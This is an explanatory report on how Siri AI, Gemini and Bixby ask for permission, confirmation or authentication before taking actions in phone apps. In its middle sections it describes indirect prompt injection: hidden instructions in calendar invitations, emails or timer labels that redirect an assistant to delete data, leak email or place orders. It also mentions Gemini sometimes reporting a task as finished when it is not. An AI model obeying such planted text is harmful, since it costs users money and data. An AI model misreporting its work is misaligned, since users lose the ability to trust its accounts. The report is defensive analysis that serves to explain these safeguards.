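# How phone assistants ask for confirmation and permission before they act

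## What can a phone assistant now do for its user, and where does the risk come from?

A phone assistant is a program that carries out requests its user speaks or types. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and for most of the years since, people used it and its rivals for a few tasks. Christoffel (2026), in *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*, lists the ones that seemed worth the effort: reminders, timers, music, and messages while driving.

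Phone assistants in 2026 do far more than before because a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, now works out how to meet a request. At Apple's developer conference in June, a presenter asked the new Siri for the World Cup schedule and then told it to plan a watch party for one of the matches. According to Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*, Siri fetched the schedule from the web, suggested dishes from the two countries playing, and found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's old messages. It then drafted an invitation with the menu and prepared to send it to a group chat. The presenter never touched an app. In several of these steps, Siri read private information or came close to contacting other people.

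### The assistants on sale

Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt assistant, can search the user's messages, emails and photos, answer questions about whatever is on the screen, and carry out actions in apps. Apple (2026) announced it on 8 June, promising a public beta, and released it with iOS 27 on 14 September. It runs on the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max and on the iPhone 16 and later models. At first it understood only English. Apple added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on 26 October, according to a company statement quoted in *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026). It is still unavailable on iPhones in the European Union, which Apple blames on the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple wrote that regulators had accepted none of its proposals for supporting rival assistants safely. At launch Apple also left out China, where it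 was still working through regulatory requirements.

Google's Gemini is the main assistant on Android. It can change several phone settings at once. For example, one sample request in Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities* sets two volumes and turns on battery saver. Gemini also works with Connected Apps, Google's name for services it has linked directly to the assistant. *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026) lists Google's own Photos and YouTube among them, along with Spotify and Canva.

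Gemini's most striking ability is screen automation, a feature still in beta that reads an app's screen and taps, scrolls and types there. *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that it started in March 2026 with six apps for rides, meals and coffee. Google spoke of more than 40 in July, and by November Siddiqui had found 114 on a list inside the stable version of Android, though some of those apps do not work with the feature yet. Google offers it to adults on a few recent premium phones, including the Pixel 10, Pixel 11 and Galaxy S26. It began in the United States and Korea, and Google extended it to the UK, India and Japan on 10 November, according to *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026).

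Samsung's Galaxy phones run Android and so come with Gemini, but Samsung adds two more assistants. Android Authority's *Here's how many AI agents Galaxy S26 series has* (2026) lists Gemini, Samsung's own Bixby, and Perplexity, from the AI search company of the same name. Bixby specialises in operating the phone itself. In the example in eWeek's *Samsung Upgrades Bixby With Natural Language AI, Perplexity Integration*, a user complains that the screen goes dark while they are still looking at it, and Bixby finds the right setting and turns it on.

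Samsung's current software, One UI 9, began to reach phones on 16 September, according to Mishra (2026) in *Which Galaxy phones get One UI 9’s Galaxy AI upgrades?*. Its successor, One UI 9.5, is in beta and lets a user build a routine that puts a question to an assistant. Siddiqui (2026), in *Samsung quietly expands Modes and Routines with AI and 7 presets*, found that Perplexity sent the question automatically, while Gemini waited for a tap. Bixby may also become able to run errands in the background, such as booking hotels, but Samsung has not shipped this feature, and the claim rests on a leak that Rao (2026) relays in *One UI 9.5 may bring AI agent capabilities to Bixby*.

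### Two routes into an app

An assistant can act inside another company's app by calling a function that the app's developer has declared, or by operating the app's screen as a person would. For example, Google suggests the request "reorder my last coffee" to its users. An assistant could carry it out by calling the coffee app's reorder function, if the developer has declared one, or by tapping through the app's screens.

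Suppose the coffee chain has declared functions for its app. A function here is a named piece of the app's code, with a plain-language description and blanks to fill in, called arguments. In *Secure your app*, a June 2026 session for developers, Apple's engineers build a function called orderTeaTool for an imaginary tea app. They describe it as ordering a particular quantity of a tea.

With functions like that in place, the coffee order would run in a loop. The assistant's software gives the model the user's request, along with the names and descriptions of the functions it may use. The model outputs a call to the function that looks up past orders. The software runs the app's code and gives the model the result, say one large flat white. The model then outputs a call to the ordering function, with the drink, size and quantity filled in. Unless a rule stops it, the software runs that call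 too, and the café receives the order without the user having seen an app.

Apple calls a declared action an App Intent. It also supplies templates for common kinds of action, called App Schemas, and Siri's model can pick any App Intent that follows one as a tool. Android's version is AppFunctions. *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) gives an example from a phone already on sale, the Galaxy S26. The owner asks Gemini for pictures of their cat, Gemini calls a function in Samsung's Gallery app, and the photos appear in Gemini's window. Connected Apps work in much the same way, through a direct link to the service.

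If the coffee app has declared nothing, Gemini can operate it through its screen instead. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* describes the steps. Gemini first checks whether a Connected App can do the job and uses it if so. Otherwise, it may ask for missing details and show the user a plan to approve. It then opens the coffee app in a virtual phone, a separate screen that runs in the background on the same device, and goes through the menus until the drink is in the cart. The user can watch live, stop the task or take it over. Gemini stops at the checkout so that the user can review the order and place it. If the user doesn't place the order, the coffee may stay in the cart.

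Singh tried almost exactly this in India, asking Gemini to repeat a coffee order from some weeks earlier in the delivery app Zomato. The order took some back-and-forth, and Gemini left the payment to Singh. Singh found it less frustrating to use apps that Gemini operated through the screen than apps it linked to directly. This is one reviewer's experience over a few errands.

App developers don't have to do anything to support the screen route, which helps to explain how Google went from six apps to over a hundred in eight months. But it also makes safety rules harder to write. The name orderTeaTool identifies what a call does, so a programmer can write a rule that blocks every such call until the user agrees, as Apple's engineers do in their session. A tap has no such label, so the assistant has to read the screen to work out whether the tap will put a coffee in the cart or buy one. This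 is partly why it matters who may use the screen route. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* describes a coming version for the assistant that a phone's maker preloads.

### Permission, confirmation, hand-off, authentication

An action is consequential if it costs money, reaches other people, reveals data, changes how the phone works or is hard to undo. Buying the coffee is consequential, unlike looking up the café's opening hours. Phone makers use several kinds of check before consequential actions, but people tend not to distinguish between them in everyday speech.

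A *permission* lets an assistant read certain data or use certain abilities until the user withdraws it. Before Gemini works in the coffee app for the first time, the user sees a pop-up requesting permission. Singh had to answer one for each app. Google's settings offer "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow". If the user picks "Always allow", the permission covers future coffee orders as well as the current one.

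A *confirmation* is a question about one action, which the assistant takes only if the user agrees. If the order needs a different delivery address, Google intends Gemini to ask the user before changing it.

In a *hand-off*, the user must perform the step personally. Google calls this "take control" and uses it for passwords, payment details and the final purchase, so Gemini stops at the checkout and the user places the order. Google's advertising page for shoppers, *Task Assistance with Gemini*, makes this less clear by promising that the buyer will always "confirm the final action", which sounds like answering a yes-or-no question.

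*Authentication* is proof that the owner is present, such as a face scan, fingerprint or passcode. Siri answers on a locked iPhone, so a stranger who picks one up can talk to it. An app's developer can therefore require the user to unlock the phone before an order goes through.

None of these can replace the others. A face scan shows that the owner is holding the phone, but not whether the owner wants a coffee. A tap on "yes" shows that somebody agreed, who could be a child with an unlocked phone. The user who gave Gemini access to the coffee app in March did not decide then what it would order in December.

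### Why a stranger's text can steer the assistant

Some of the risk comes from the assistant's own mistakes. Google warns that Gemini can tap the wrong button, add the wrong quantity or report a task as finished when it is not. The rest comes from other people and has to do with how language models process text.

A language model takes in a single sequence of text and produces a continuation. That sequence includes the user's request, any email the user wants summarised, and the result of every function call. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but that they cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. A developer can put tags around the email and add a warning not to follow instructions between them, but the tags and the warning are part of the same sequence. Training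 can make a model follow the warning more often but cannot guarantee that it always will.

Willison, a programmer, named this weakness "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as commands in the site's database. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models in ordinary use have no separate channel for data.

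Untrusted content is anything the assistant reads that someone other than the user could have written. An *indirect prompt injection* is a set of instructions hidden in such content that leads the model to do what the attacker wants. The attacker never has to interact with the assistant, because the user brings the text in while asking about something else. In Apple's example, the user wants help planning a tea party, and the app adds the user's calendar to the request. Anyone can send a calendar invitation, and one of the entries contains an instruction to delete the user's data.

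Apple's engineers distinguish two things an injection can do. It can alter the details of an action the user asked for, so that a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. It can also change which action the model picks. For example, the user asks for a summary of an email, and the assistant instead sends the email's text to the attacker by adding it to a web address the attacker chose and opening that address.

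Willison uses "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send information out. An attacker can trick an assistant with all three into fetching the data and passing it on. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which such attacks had worked since 2023, and says the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took out. That route can be hard to spot. In the 2025 EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's office assistant, Scientific American reports, the data left through an image that the software loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. Such routes are harder to block in a phone assistant, because sending things to people is a large part of what its user wants it to do.

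Apple adopts the trifecta but widens its last element from sending information out to any action with a side effect. In the tea app, ordering spends money, posting to a public feed can leak secrets, and deleting a photo may lose it for good. Even setting a kitchen timer carries some risk, because the model writes the timer's label. An injection can make it put further instructions there, which the model will read the next time the user asks what timers are running. The wider version fits phones better because some of these attacks need no private data. For example, an invitation that made an assistant order forty boxes of tea would cost the user money without stealing anything.

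### Too few questions or too many

Apple tells developers that indirect prompt injection remains a research problem and that, for now, they can only work out how exposed an app is and reduce the exposure. Asking the user before acting is one obvious way to reduce it, but it is hard to decide how often to ask. Google's list of mistakes that Gemini can make includes both completing a purchase without the user's permission and asking the user to take over a step it could have done itself. An unapproved purchase costs the user money, while an assistant that keeps stopping saves no work, and users soon give its questions less attention. An assistant that performs twenty actions a day and asks before each one would ask 7,300 questions a year. If one of them came from an attack, the user would have to notice it among thousands that were safe to approve.

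Users can't easily rely on watching the assistant work. Google calls monitoring the most important protection during screen automation and asks users to read each confirmation closely, but it also markets the feature to shoppers as a way to save mental energy. A user who follows every tap saves little effort over placing the order themselves. Apple and Google compromise differently. On the iPhone, software estimates the risk of each action in its context and asks the user when the estimate is high, while Google leaves certain kinds of steps, especially payment, to the user.

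## When does Siri ask before it acts?

By default, Siri reads a text message back to the user and waits for approval before sending it. For many other actions in iOS 27, whether Siri asks first depends on the software's estimate of the risk. Apple has described this estimate to developers in outline but has not published a list of high-risk actions. Whether Siri asks also depends on its version, and many iPhones still run older ones.

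### The older confirm step

Developers have been able to connect their apps to Siri since 2016, when Apple released SiriKit, a set of fixed request types such as sending a message or booking a ride. Apple's design guidance splits each request into phases. In the first, "resolve", Siri collects the details. If the user wants to message Amy and has several contacts with that name, Siri can ask which one they mean. In the next, "confirm", the user can check the request before the app carries it out. Apple tells developers that tasks with a financial impact require confirmation.

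In the confirm step for a message, the app also checks that its service is available and that it can send the message, according to Apple's developer reference page *confirm(intent:completion:)*. The app then gives Siri the details to confirm with the user.

In 2022, iOS 16 introduced App Intents, which let developers define their own actions instead of choosing from Apple's list. To get the user's approval for one of these actions, a developer had to write the question into the app. Apple's documentation page *requestConfirmation()* describes the command for this, which shows a prompt and lets the app continue if the user agrees. If the user cancels, the command produces an error and the app can stop. Apple advises developers to use the command before any work that might be destructive or unsafe, but lets them decide which work qualifies.

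The same release let users turn off Siri's confirmation question for messages. Until then, Siri had read every message back, which MacRumors' *iOS 16* calls a nuisance in a long conversation. With the new Automatically Send Messages setting on, Siri sent the text unless the user asked to change or cancel it.

The setting that lets Siri send messages without confirmation still exists and is still off by default. Rees (2026), in *Send Text Messages via Siri Automatically without Confirmation*, found it in November on an iPhone 18 Pro Max with iOS 27, under Settings > Siri > Responses. Further switches extend it to headphones, Home and CarPlay, Apple's system for car screens. Replies to messages that Siri reads aloud have had their own switch, called Reply without Confirmation in earlier versions of iOS.

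A third setting, called Confirm Requests, applies to ChatGPT, which Siri can consult for answers. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, the iPhone may ask before it sends a request to ChatGPT, and the user can turn this off. Asking first protects personal data, since a request can include a whole document. In one of the guide's examples, the user asks ChatGPT to summarise a home inspection report.

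With each of these switches on, the user gives permission in advance instead of confirming each action. A user who turns on Automatically Send Messages for the drive to work also approves every later message, including any that Siri gets wrong.

### Three versions of Siri

Apple lists three versions of Siri for iPhones with iOS 27. Siri AI, which Apple still labels a beta, runs only if the user turns it on in Settings. People with a recent iPhone who leave Siri AI off have "Siri Classic". Plain Siri runs on phones that cannot use Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its AI features, and on phones where the user has turned those features off. Two people with the same software update can therefore get different questions from Siri. Rees does not mention which version the test phone was running, so the test shows the default in iOS 27 but not whether all three versions share it.

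Siri AI also still supports the older design, SiriKit. In Apple's *Do we need to migrate SiriKit INIntent to AppIntent for Siri AI?*, an Apple engineer tells the developer of a messaging app that Siri AI works with SiriKit's message request and most of its other request types. The engineer recommends adding the newer App Schemas and keeping SiriKit for devices without Siri AI. A messaging app may therefore contain both designs for years.

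### How iOS 27 works out whether to ask

In the older design, Siri matched the user's request to an action that an app offered. In Siri AI, a language model chooses the action, and text from a stranger can lead it to choose one the user never wanted. Apple therefore added a check after the model chooses an action and before the app's code runs.

*Secure your app*, Apple's June session for developers, describes Siri's check before it acts, using an imaginary tea app. Suppose a user of the app asks Siri to delete a blurry photo from a party.

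1. The model picks the app's photo-deleting App Intent and fills in which photo to delete.
2. Before any of the app's code runs, iOS passes the intent's risk data to a component that Apple calls Risk Evaluation. This data is fixed in advance and reflects the side effects that the action can have.
3. Risk Evaluation also takes in the current state of the system and combines the two into an overall risk.
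4. If that risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm. If not, the intent runs.
5. If the user agrees, the intent runs as normal. If the user declines, iOS never starts it, and the photo stays where it is.

In a companion session, *Explore advanced App Intents features for Siri and Apple Intelligence*, Apple (2026) says that Siri asks for confirmation after it has gathered all the details and just before the intent runs. Because the model has already filled in the recipient of a message by then, the question can reveal that an injection has swapped the recipient, provided that it shows the recipient and the user reads it. Siri can also include the title and picture that an app supplies for an item, so that the user sees which photo or event the action will affect.

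Some of Siri's questions only ask for a missing detail, such as which Amy to message, and the user's answer doesn't amount to a considered approval of the message. Apple is trying to make such questions rarer. Apps can report what people do by hand, such as usually messaging a certain friend in a certain app, and Siri can then infer which app to use. Apple also advises developers to ask clarifying questions sparingly.

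### Deleting a photo

The fixed risk data comes from the App Schema. The tea app's developer builds the photo-deleting intent on a schema called deleteAssets, which Apple has marked as destructive. The intent inherits that mark automatically.

This fixes a weakness of the older design, in which an app asked only if its developer had thought to add the question. A delete button now carries the same mark however careful its developer was. Apple considers three kinds of action riskier: deleting things from the device, actions that can send data out, and changing content the user shares with other people.

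Even so, Apple does not promise that Siri will ask before every deletion. In the session, its engineers say confirmations are "more likely" for high-risk actions. An Apple engineer writes in Apple's *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX* that Siri "may automatically confirm" actions such as deletions, meaning that it may ask the user first. A developer cannot tell from this whether Siri would ask both before deleting one photo and before deleting a thousand.

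### Setting a timer

Apple's second example is the tea app's brewing timer, which the app sets through a schema called createTimer. The schema includes an optional label, which an injection can fill with instructions for later.

Suppose a stranger emails the user a tea recipe, and the user asks Siri to set a timer for the brewing time it gives. The recipe contains a hidden instruction to label the timer with a command, for example to forward the user's latest email to a certain address. The timer starts, and nothing else happens until the user asks Siri to list the timers.

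Apple uses the current state of the system to decide whether in-between actions such as createTimer count as high-risk. If createTimer always did, Siri would ask for approval every time somebody set a timer, and if it never did, an attacker would have a reliable place to leave instructions.

Apple doesn't say what that state includes. It probably includes whether the model has just read untrusted content, since Apple's engineers talk of actions that become dangerous in a "poisoned context". If so, an egg timer set by voice would start at once, while a timer set from a stranger's email could make Siri ask first. The question would help most if it showed the timer's label, because a user who saw only "Set a timer for four minutes?" would have no reason to refuse.

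### Private and shared content

Whether Siri asks first also depends on who else the action affects. In Apple's companion session, an engineer uses Siri with a sample calendar app. Siri may change a personal event without asking, but it may ask before changing one called Crew Lunch, because other people are attending.

Siri relies on the app to indicate whether an item's owner has shared it or made it public. By default, Siri treats an item as private and may skip the confirmation. To change that, the developer adds a few lines of code that report the item's status. Apple gives the example of a photo album, which an app can mark as shared with the family, public, or both. The app also has to keep this information current.

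So the developer still has some influence over how often Siri asks. If a calendar app never reports which events have guests, Siri will treat a meeting of forty people like a private reminder. If the owner shares an album and the app doesn't update its status, Siri will still treat the album as private. Users can't easily find out whether a developer has made an app report this information.

### Actions outside Apple's templates

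Many apps do things that don't fit any of Apple's schemas. Developers can still offer these actions to Siri as App Shortcuts, which Apple limits to ten per app.

Apple's statements about confirmations for actions that don't use a schema don't quite match. *Secure your app* says that every intent has risk data, but then explains that the data belongs to the schemas. In the forum exchange about confirmations, a developer wants Siri to warn that a clean-up command will delete 42 database entries. The Apple engineer replies that developers who don't use a schema can add their own question with requestConfirmation. It is safest to assume that the older rule still applies to these actions, and that Siri asks the user only if the developer wrote a question.

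That could matter most for purchases. Apple's SiriKit guidance requires confirmation when money is involved, but its engineers don't include spending among the three kinds of risky action they list for the new system. They do treat ordering tea as a financial risk, but in their example an assistant that the developer built into the tea app places the order, not Siri, and the developer writes the confirmation check.

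That check ignores context, so the app asks about every order, even the user's usual tea on an ordinary morning. This is somewhat inconvenient for the user, but anyone who reads the code can tell exactly when the app will ask, which neither the developer nor the user can do with Siri's own risk check.

### On a locked iPhone

To stop a thief from using Siri on a locked iPhone, Apple makes the person unlock the phone first. A confirmation wouldn't help, because the thief would agree to it.

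Developers use an authentication policy to control whether an action requires authentication. Apple's *IntentAuthenticationPolicy* lists three options. An action can run at any time, even on a locked phone, it can require authentication, or it can require the person to unlock the device that runs it. The last option presumably matters when someone speaks to one Apple device and another runs the action.

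For an intent that the developer writes from scratch, the default is the most permissive of the three. Apple's *authenticationPolicy* states that it runs without authentication, even on a locked device, unless the developer chooses otherwise. In Apple's *App Intents vs. Lock Screen*, a developer asks whether an app can place an order from the lock screen "without any intervention", and an Apple engineer answers by pointing to the policy setting.

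Intents based on a schema follow a stricter rule. Apple gives every schema a default policy that reflects how sensitive the action and its data are, and the intent inherits it. The developer can make the policy stricter but not weaker. Apple's engineers demonstrate this with the photo-deleting intent, supposing that its schema requires authentication. If the developer sets no policy, the intent requires authentication too. If the developer tries to let it run on a locked phone, the app fails to build, and an error message shows the weakest policy allowed.

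This deterministic defence is unusually firm because it takes effect before the app reaches anyone's phone. The model has no part in the decision, so no wording in an email can bypass it. But it doesn't protect against an injection that arrives while the owner is using an unlocked phone, which is when people are most likely to have Siri read their messages and invitations.

Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*, another answer to a developer, suggests that the unlocking rule may also be partly flexible. It says that iOS uses a changing risk estimate to trigger both confirmations and authentication checks. The June session describes only the fixed policies, and Apple has not explained how they work with the risk estimate.

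### What Siri AI does in practice

Everything above about Siri AI comes from Apple's instructions to developers. Reports from people who have used it are less detailed, and many date from the test versions of June to August. Reviewers mostly wanted to know whether Siri AI could do a task. In one of the larger tests, the technology writer David Pogue tried 125 requests, and Christoffel describes the test as a guide to what Siri AI can do. If a review doesn't mention a confirmation, Siri may not have asked for one, or the reviewer may not have thought it worth reporting.

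Sending a message is the best-documented case of Siri asking before it acts. According to Rees's guide from November, Siri repeats the message and asks before sending it, unless the user has turned on Automatically Send Messages. Users can also have Siri AI write a message inside the Messages app. In iGeeksBlog's *Apple just upgraded Messages in iOS 27*, a reviewer of the test version asked for a polite note about being 20 minutes late for dinner and got a draft that could be edited before sending. A separate question is less necessary here because the user can already see the draft.

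Apple's documents suggest that Siri will probably ask before it deletes something, and the companion session gives cancelling a calendar event as an example of a request that Siri can ask about. Apple also advertises deletion as an ordinary use of Siri AI. Cult of Mac's early hands-on includes a screenshot of Apple's sample requests, two of which are to delete a reminder to call someone and to delete a group of browser tabs, but the screenshot doesn't show how Siri responds. Siri could reasonably treat deleting a reminder differently from deleting a photo album, because losing a reminder matters little to most people, but Apple has not said whether it does.

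The available accounts suggest that Siri AI usually changes a setting without asking first. In Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better?*, a reviewer of the test version asked Siri to turn on a 7:30 alarm, then asked what other alarms there were around that time. Siri named two and turned them on when the reviewer told it to. *Siri AI Beta* (2026) quotes the journalist Federico Viticci, who found that Siri could set several timers from one command. Popular Science's *Every cool thing you can do with Apple’s new Siri AI app* suggests asking Siri to raise the screen brightness or turn on airplane mode. None of these accounts mentions a confirmation.

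Skipping confirmation makes sense for brightness, because the user can see the change and undo it. Airplane mode has a bigger effect because it blocks calls, though one tap reverses it. None of these tests involved text written by a stranger, so they can't show whether Siri becomes more careful with timers right after reading an email, as Apple's design implies.

**Placing an order.** The only evidence on orders comes from documents, which leave much of the behaviour up to the app. An order that goes through SiriKit should bring up a confirmation, because Apple requires one for financial tasks. If the developer wrote the intent from scratch, what Siri asks for depends on whether the developer added a confirmation question and which lock-screen policy they chose. If the app takes payment through Apple Pay, the user must also authorise the payment.

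### What Apple has not published

Apple hasn't published the risk level of each schema or the threshold at which Siri asks for confirmation. It hasn't said whether Risk Evaluation follows fixed rules or uses a trained model. If it uses a model, the decision to ask would be probabilistic, though a user's refusal would still reliably stop the action. Apple also hasn't released figures on how often Siri asks, how often people say no, or how many of its questions concern actions the user never requested.

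There is a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret, because an attacker who knew the threshold could look for actions just below it or spread an attack over several of them. But the secrecy also means that developers can't predict when Siri will ask. Siri asks before the app's code starts, while requestConfirmation runs inside that code. A developer who adds a question to be safe may therefore make the user approve the same deletion twice, but without it the user may not be asked at all.

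Apple has also not explained how the user's settings interact with the risk check. Someone may have turned on Automatically Send Messages in 2022, when Siri sent only what its user dictated. Siri AI can compose a message from the contents of other messages and emails, so the same setting may now let Siri send text that a stranger influenced. A sensible design would still require confirmation when the risk was high, even with the setting on. Rees reports that Siri does not ask once the setting is on, but does not describe a test with untrusted content.

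In Apple's *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asks whether an app can declare how risky an action is, how it can require extra authentication for sensitive steps, and whether it can show users a record of what Siri did for them and when. The Apple engineer was there to discuss a different framework and suggested asking in the main forums.

A record of Siri's actions would help anyone who finds a photo missing or a message they don't remember sending. The closest thing Apple describes is the new Siri app, which Apple's *iPhone User Guide* says keeps all of a user's conversations in one place. Before the launch, The Next Web's *Apple’s Siri app in iOS 27 will auto-delete your chats* relayed a Bloomberg report that users could keep conversations for 30 days, a year or indefinitely. With the 30-day setting, a user who noticed a missing photo after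 two months would no longer have the conversation to check.

The guide does not specify whether the app lists the actions Siri took or the ones the user refused. iOS keeps a temporary log of some actions people perform by hand in their apps, but this is meant to help Siri predict what they want next. To trace an attack like the one with the timer, a user would need to know which email the model had processed before it generated the label, and Apple has not described any record that would show this.

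## When does Gemini ask, and when does it hand the phone back?

During screen automation, Gemini usually stops at the checkout. This is one of several checks, none of which Google guarantees. Gemini handles calls and text messages differently, and Google's instructions for them don't include a confirmation step. Gemini also has a background mode, now called Tasks, which can buy things itself if the user approves.

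### Booking a ride through the screen

"Book a ride to the airport" is one of Google's sample requests for screen automation. Before Gemini can carry out this request for the first time, the user has to let it read and operate other apps' screens.

This permission seems to work at two levels. Google's help page describes a single setting for screen automation as a whole, while a pop-up that Techlicious showed in May approves one specific app, which matches what Singh saw in November. Google's *Android’s Agentic Future*, a May 2026 statement of the company's safety rules, promised switches for individual apps later in the year. On a Pixel 10 in late November, Singh could not find even the general setting, and the only way to learn whether the feature worked was to ask Gemini to do something in a supported app. A user with such a phone can approve an app in the pop-up but may struggle to find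 where to withdraw that approval.

Google tells users to review Gemini's plan for the task "if needed", so some tasks presumably start without one. To change the plan, the user types a correction. The plan comes before Gemini starts work in the ride app, so it probably can't include the fare, and a user who approves it hasn't yet agreed to a price.

Gemini now opens the ride app in its virtual phone. It keeps working if the user closes the chat, so the user has to tap "Stop task" to end it. The "View progress" button, in the chat and in a notification, opens the live view, where the user can also take control. According to Google's May statement, a small marker that the user can't dismiss stays at the top of the screen while Gemini works.

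The live view has not always worked. 9to5Google's *Gemini can now order your lunch as Android app control rolls out* reports that a tester of the March release got stuck in a full-screen view of the task and had to force the phone to restart. This was one early bug, but it affected the view Google tells people to use for their own protection.

When Gemini reaches the last step of booking a ride, it alerts the user, who confirms in the ride app. In 9to5Google's test, the alert came with a strong vibration, which is useful if the phone is in a pocket.

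In its May statement, Google also said that Gemini starts automating a task only when the user tells it to, and can access only the apps the user has allowed. Android's Privacy Dashboard, a screen that shows which apps have used sensitive data, would soon list which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. This list would help a user check whether Gemini had opened the wrong app, but it would be less useful for finding out what Gemini had done there or for investigating a problem noticed two days later.

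### Hand-off, confirmation and refusal

Google's help page sorts the risky steps of a task by how much the user has to do.

Gemini may hand the phone back to the user to enter information such as passwords or payment details, sign in to an app, create an account, or finalise a transaction. Google tells users to take control and enter passwords and card numbers in the app, never in the chat.

For some other steps, Gemini should ask and then act. Google's examples are sending a message to a driver and changing a delivery address.

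Gemini should refuse some tasks altogether, including those that could be harmful, fall outside what Google built the feature for, or break Google's policy on prohibited uses of AI. Google also says it designed Gemini to use only the apps and take only the actions relevant to the task.

A hand-off usually gives the user better information than a confirmation. When Gemini hands the phone back at checkout, the user sees the food app's own page, with the total and the address the app will use. If Gemini has misunderstood the request, the page still shows what is in the cart. A confirmation may show only Gemini's description of what it is about to do, and if Gemini has misread the screen, that description can repeat the mistake.

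The user still has to read the checkout page carefully, because Gemini has made every choice up to that point. In a test by Siddiqui, Gemini ordered a meal on Zomato, chose the portion size and added a free dessert to the cart. On Uber Eats, 9to5Google found that Gemini skipped the pages that offer extras and went straight to the page for adding a tip and placing the order. This saves time, but a user who wanted a drink with their meal has to notice that it's missing.

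Google's examples of these steps don't include cancelling a hotel booking or accepting an app's new terms, so it's unclear how Gemini handles them. Cancelling a booking can cost as much as making one, and accepting new terms can commit the user to a subscription. Gemini might treat a cancellation as a transaction and hand it to the user, treat it as a changed detail and ask, or do neither.

### Is the stop at the checkout a guarantee?

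When screen automation arrived in March, Android Authority's *Google Gemini’s task automation is finally live on the Galaxy S26* reported that Google does not let Gemini press the final "place order" or "pay" button, for safety reasons. The published tests fit this. In 9to5Google's test, Gemini put a chicken sandwich in the cart and left the checkout to the tester. It did the same for Siddiqui and for Singh in November.

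Other accounts say that Gemini asks for confirmation. Android Central's *Google just gave Gemini the power to control apps* said that Gemini asks before completing an order, which suggests that the user says yes and Gemini presses the button. Google's May statement likewise says that Google designed Gemini to require confirmation before making purchases. But the help page lists finalising a transaction among the steps where the user takes control, and the tests support the help page, since the testers had to make the payment themselves.

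Google's help page is also more cautious than the press reports. It says only that Gemini "may pause" for these steps, and it lists placing an order without permission as a possible mistake.

The tests can't show that such a mistake never happens. Even if a tester placed 300 similar orders and Gemini stopped at the checkout every time, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as one in a hundred. That limit comes from a common statistical rule of thumb, which divides three by the number of trials and gives 95 per cent confidence. The published tests cover only a few orders, and none of the testers reported trying an app that contained hostile text.

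Google's warning about prompt injection is better evidence on whether the model decides when to stop. According to the warning, hidden instructions could make Gemini, for example, place an order without the user's confirmation, change a delivery address, or send messages through an app's chat. Gemini normally stops at steps like these. If ordinary software blocked the final tap regardless of the model's output, hidden instructions could not make Gemini place the order. The warning therefore suggests that the model at least partly decides when to stop. It doesn't prove this, because companies often write warnings broadly to protect themselves, and Google may have a stricter block that it hasn't described.

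A strict block would also be hard to build because taps carry no label that a rule could check. Blocking every button marked "Confirm" would interrupt harmless steps, and a fixed list of final buttons would miss any that an app's designers had recently changed.

A user can reasonably expect Gemini to stop before paying, but relying on that alone is risky. According to its help page, Google holds users responsible for Gemini's mistakes, including unexpected purchases. If the shopping app or the bank requires a fingerprint before each payment, that check can still stop an order when Gemini fails to.

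### More phones and more kinds of app

Screen automation first worked only on the Galaxy S26. Android Central's *Gemini on the Pixel 10 can now handle tasks* then reported that it had come to the Pixel 10 series in the United States. Over the summer, according to Rijo, the wider set of features that Google calls Gemini Intelligence reached the Pixel 11 and Samsung's Z Fold8, Z Fold8 Ultra and Z Flip8 folding phones.

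On 10 November, Google added three more countries, and *Gemini Intelligence* (Thirumalai, 2026) announced the first Motorola phone with these features, the Signature 27. American customers could preorder it from 19 November, but Rijo found no shipping date. Older Android phones and most cheaper ones still lack screen automation. In June, Google also excluded work, school and supervised accounts, so parents can't give a child screen automation through a supervised account.

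Gemini may operate only the apps on a list that Google sends to phones from its servers. Siddiqui saw Google add eight apps to the list in two days, most of them for Australia and Canada, where Google doesn't yet offer the feature. In India, Gemini can order through Zomato but not through its rival Swiggy, which isn't on the list. A test version of Android had 20 more entries, but these may never reach the public.

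When Gemini can use more kinds of apps, failing to ask for confirmation can do more harm. An unwanted coffee is a small loss, but Google now also lists booking flights, getting event tickets, and buying and selling products among Gemini's tasks. The list of apps includes Microsoft Outlook, Teams and Slack, although Siddiqui found that Gemini can't yet work directly in some office apps, such as Outlook. If Google enables them, the most common consequential action there will be sending a message to a colleague or client. Gemini should ask before it sends one, but it may not hand the phone back to the user as it does for purchases.

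### Calls, texts and WhatsApp

Gemini makes calls and sends texts through Connected Apps, so the rules for screen automation don't apply. The settings are also separate, so choosing "Do not allow" for screen automation stops Gemini from tapping through the Uber app but not from sending texts.

The Phone, Messages and WhatsApp connections work automatically if the phone's permissions allow it. In a sample conversation from Google's *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, the user searches for nearby Thai restaurants, asks for a summary of the second one's reviews, and then says "Ok, call this restaurant". Google doesn't describe a step where the user approves the number, but it does tell users not to call emergency services this way.

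Google's *Send messages with the Gemini mobile app on Android* has similar examples. In one, the user says "Text", a name and the message, and Google doesn't mention Gemini asking anything before sending it. In another, the user has Gemini write a congratulations message, asks for a haiku instead, and then tells Gemini to send it. Because the user has seen the haiku, the instruction to send it works much like a confirmation. A user who dictates a message can't check it before it is sent unless Gemini shows it or reads it aloud first.

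These instructions cover ordinary use and don't fully describe what Gemini does. They also tell the user to "follow the on-screen instructions" when connecting an app, so Gemini may ask questions that Google doesn't describe. By default, Siri reads a message back before sending it, but Google doesn't promise anything similar for Gemini.

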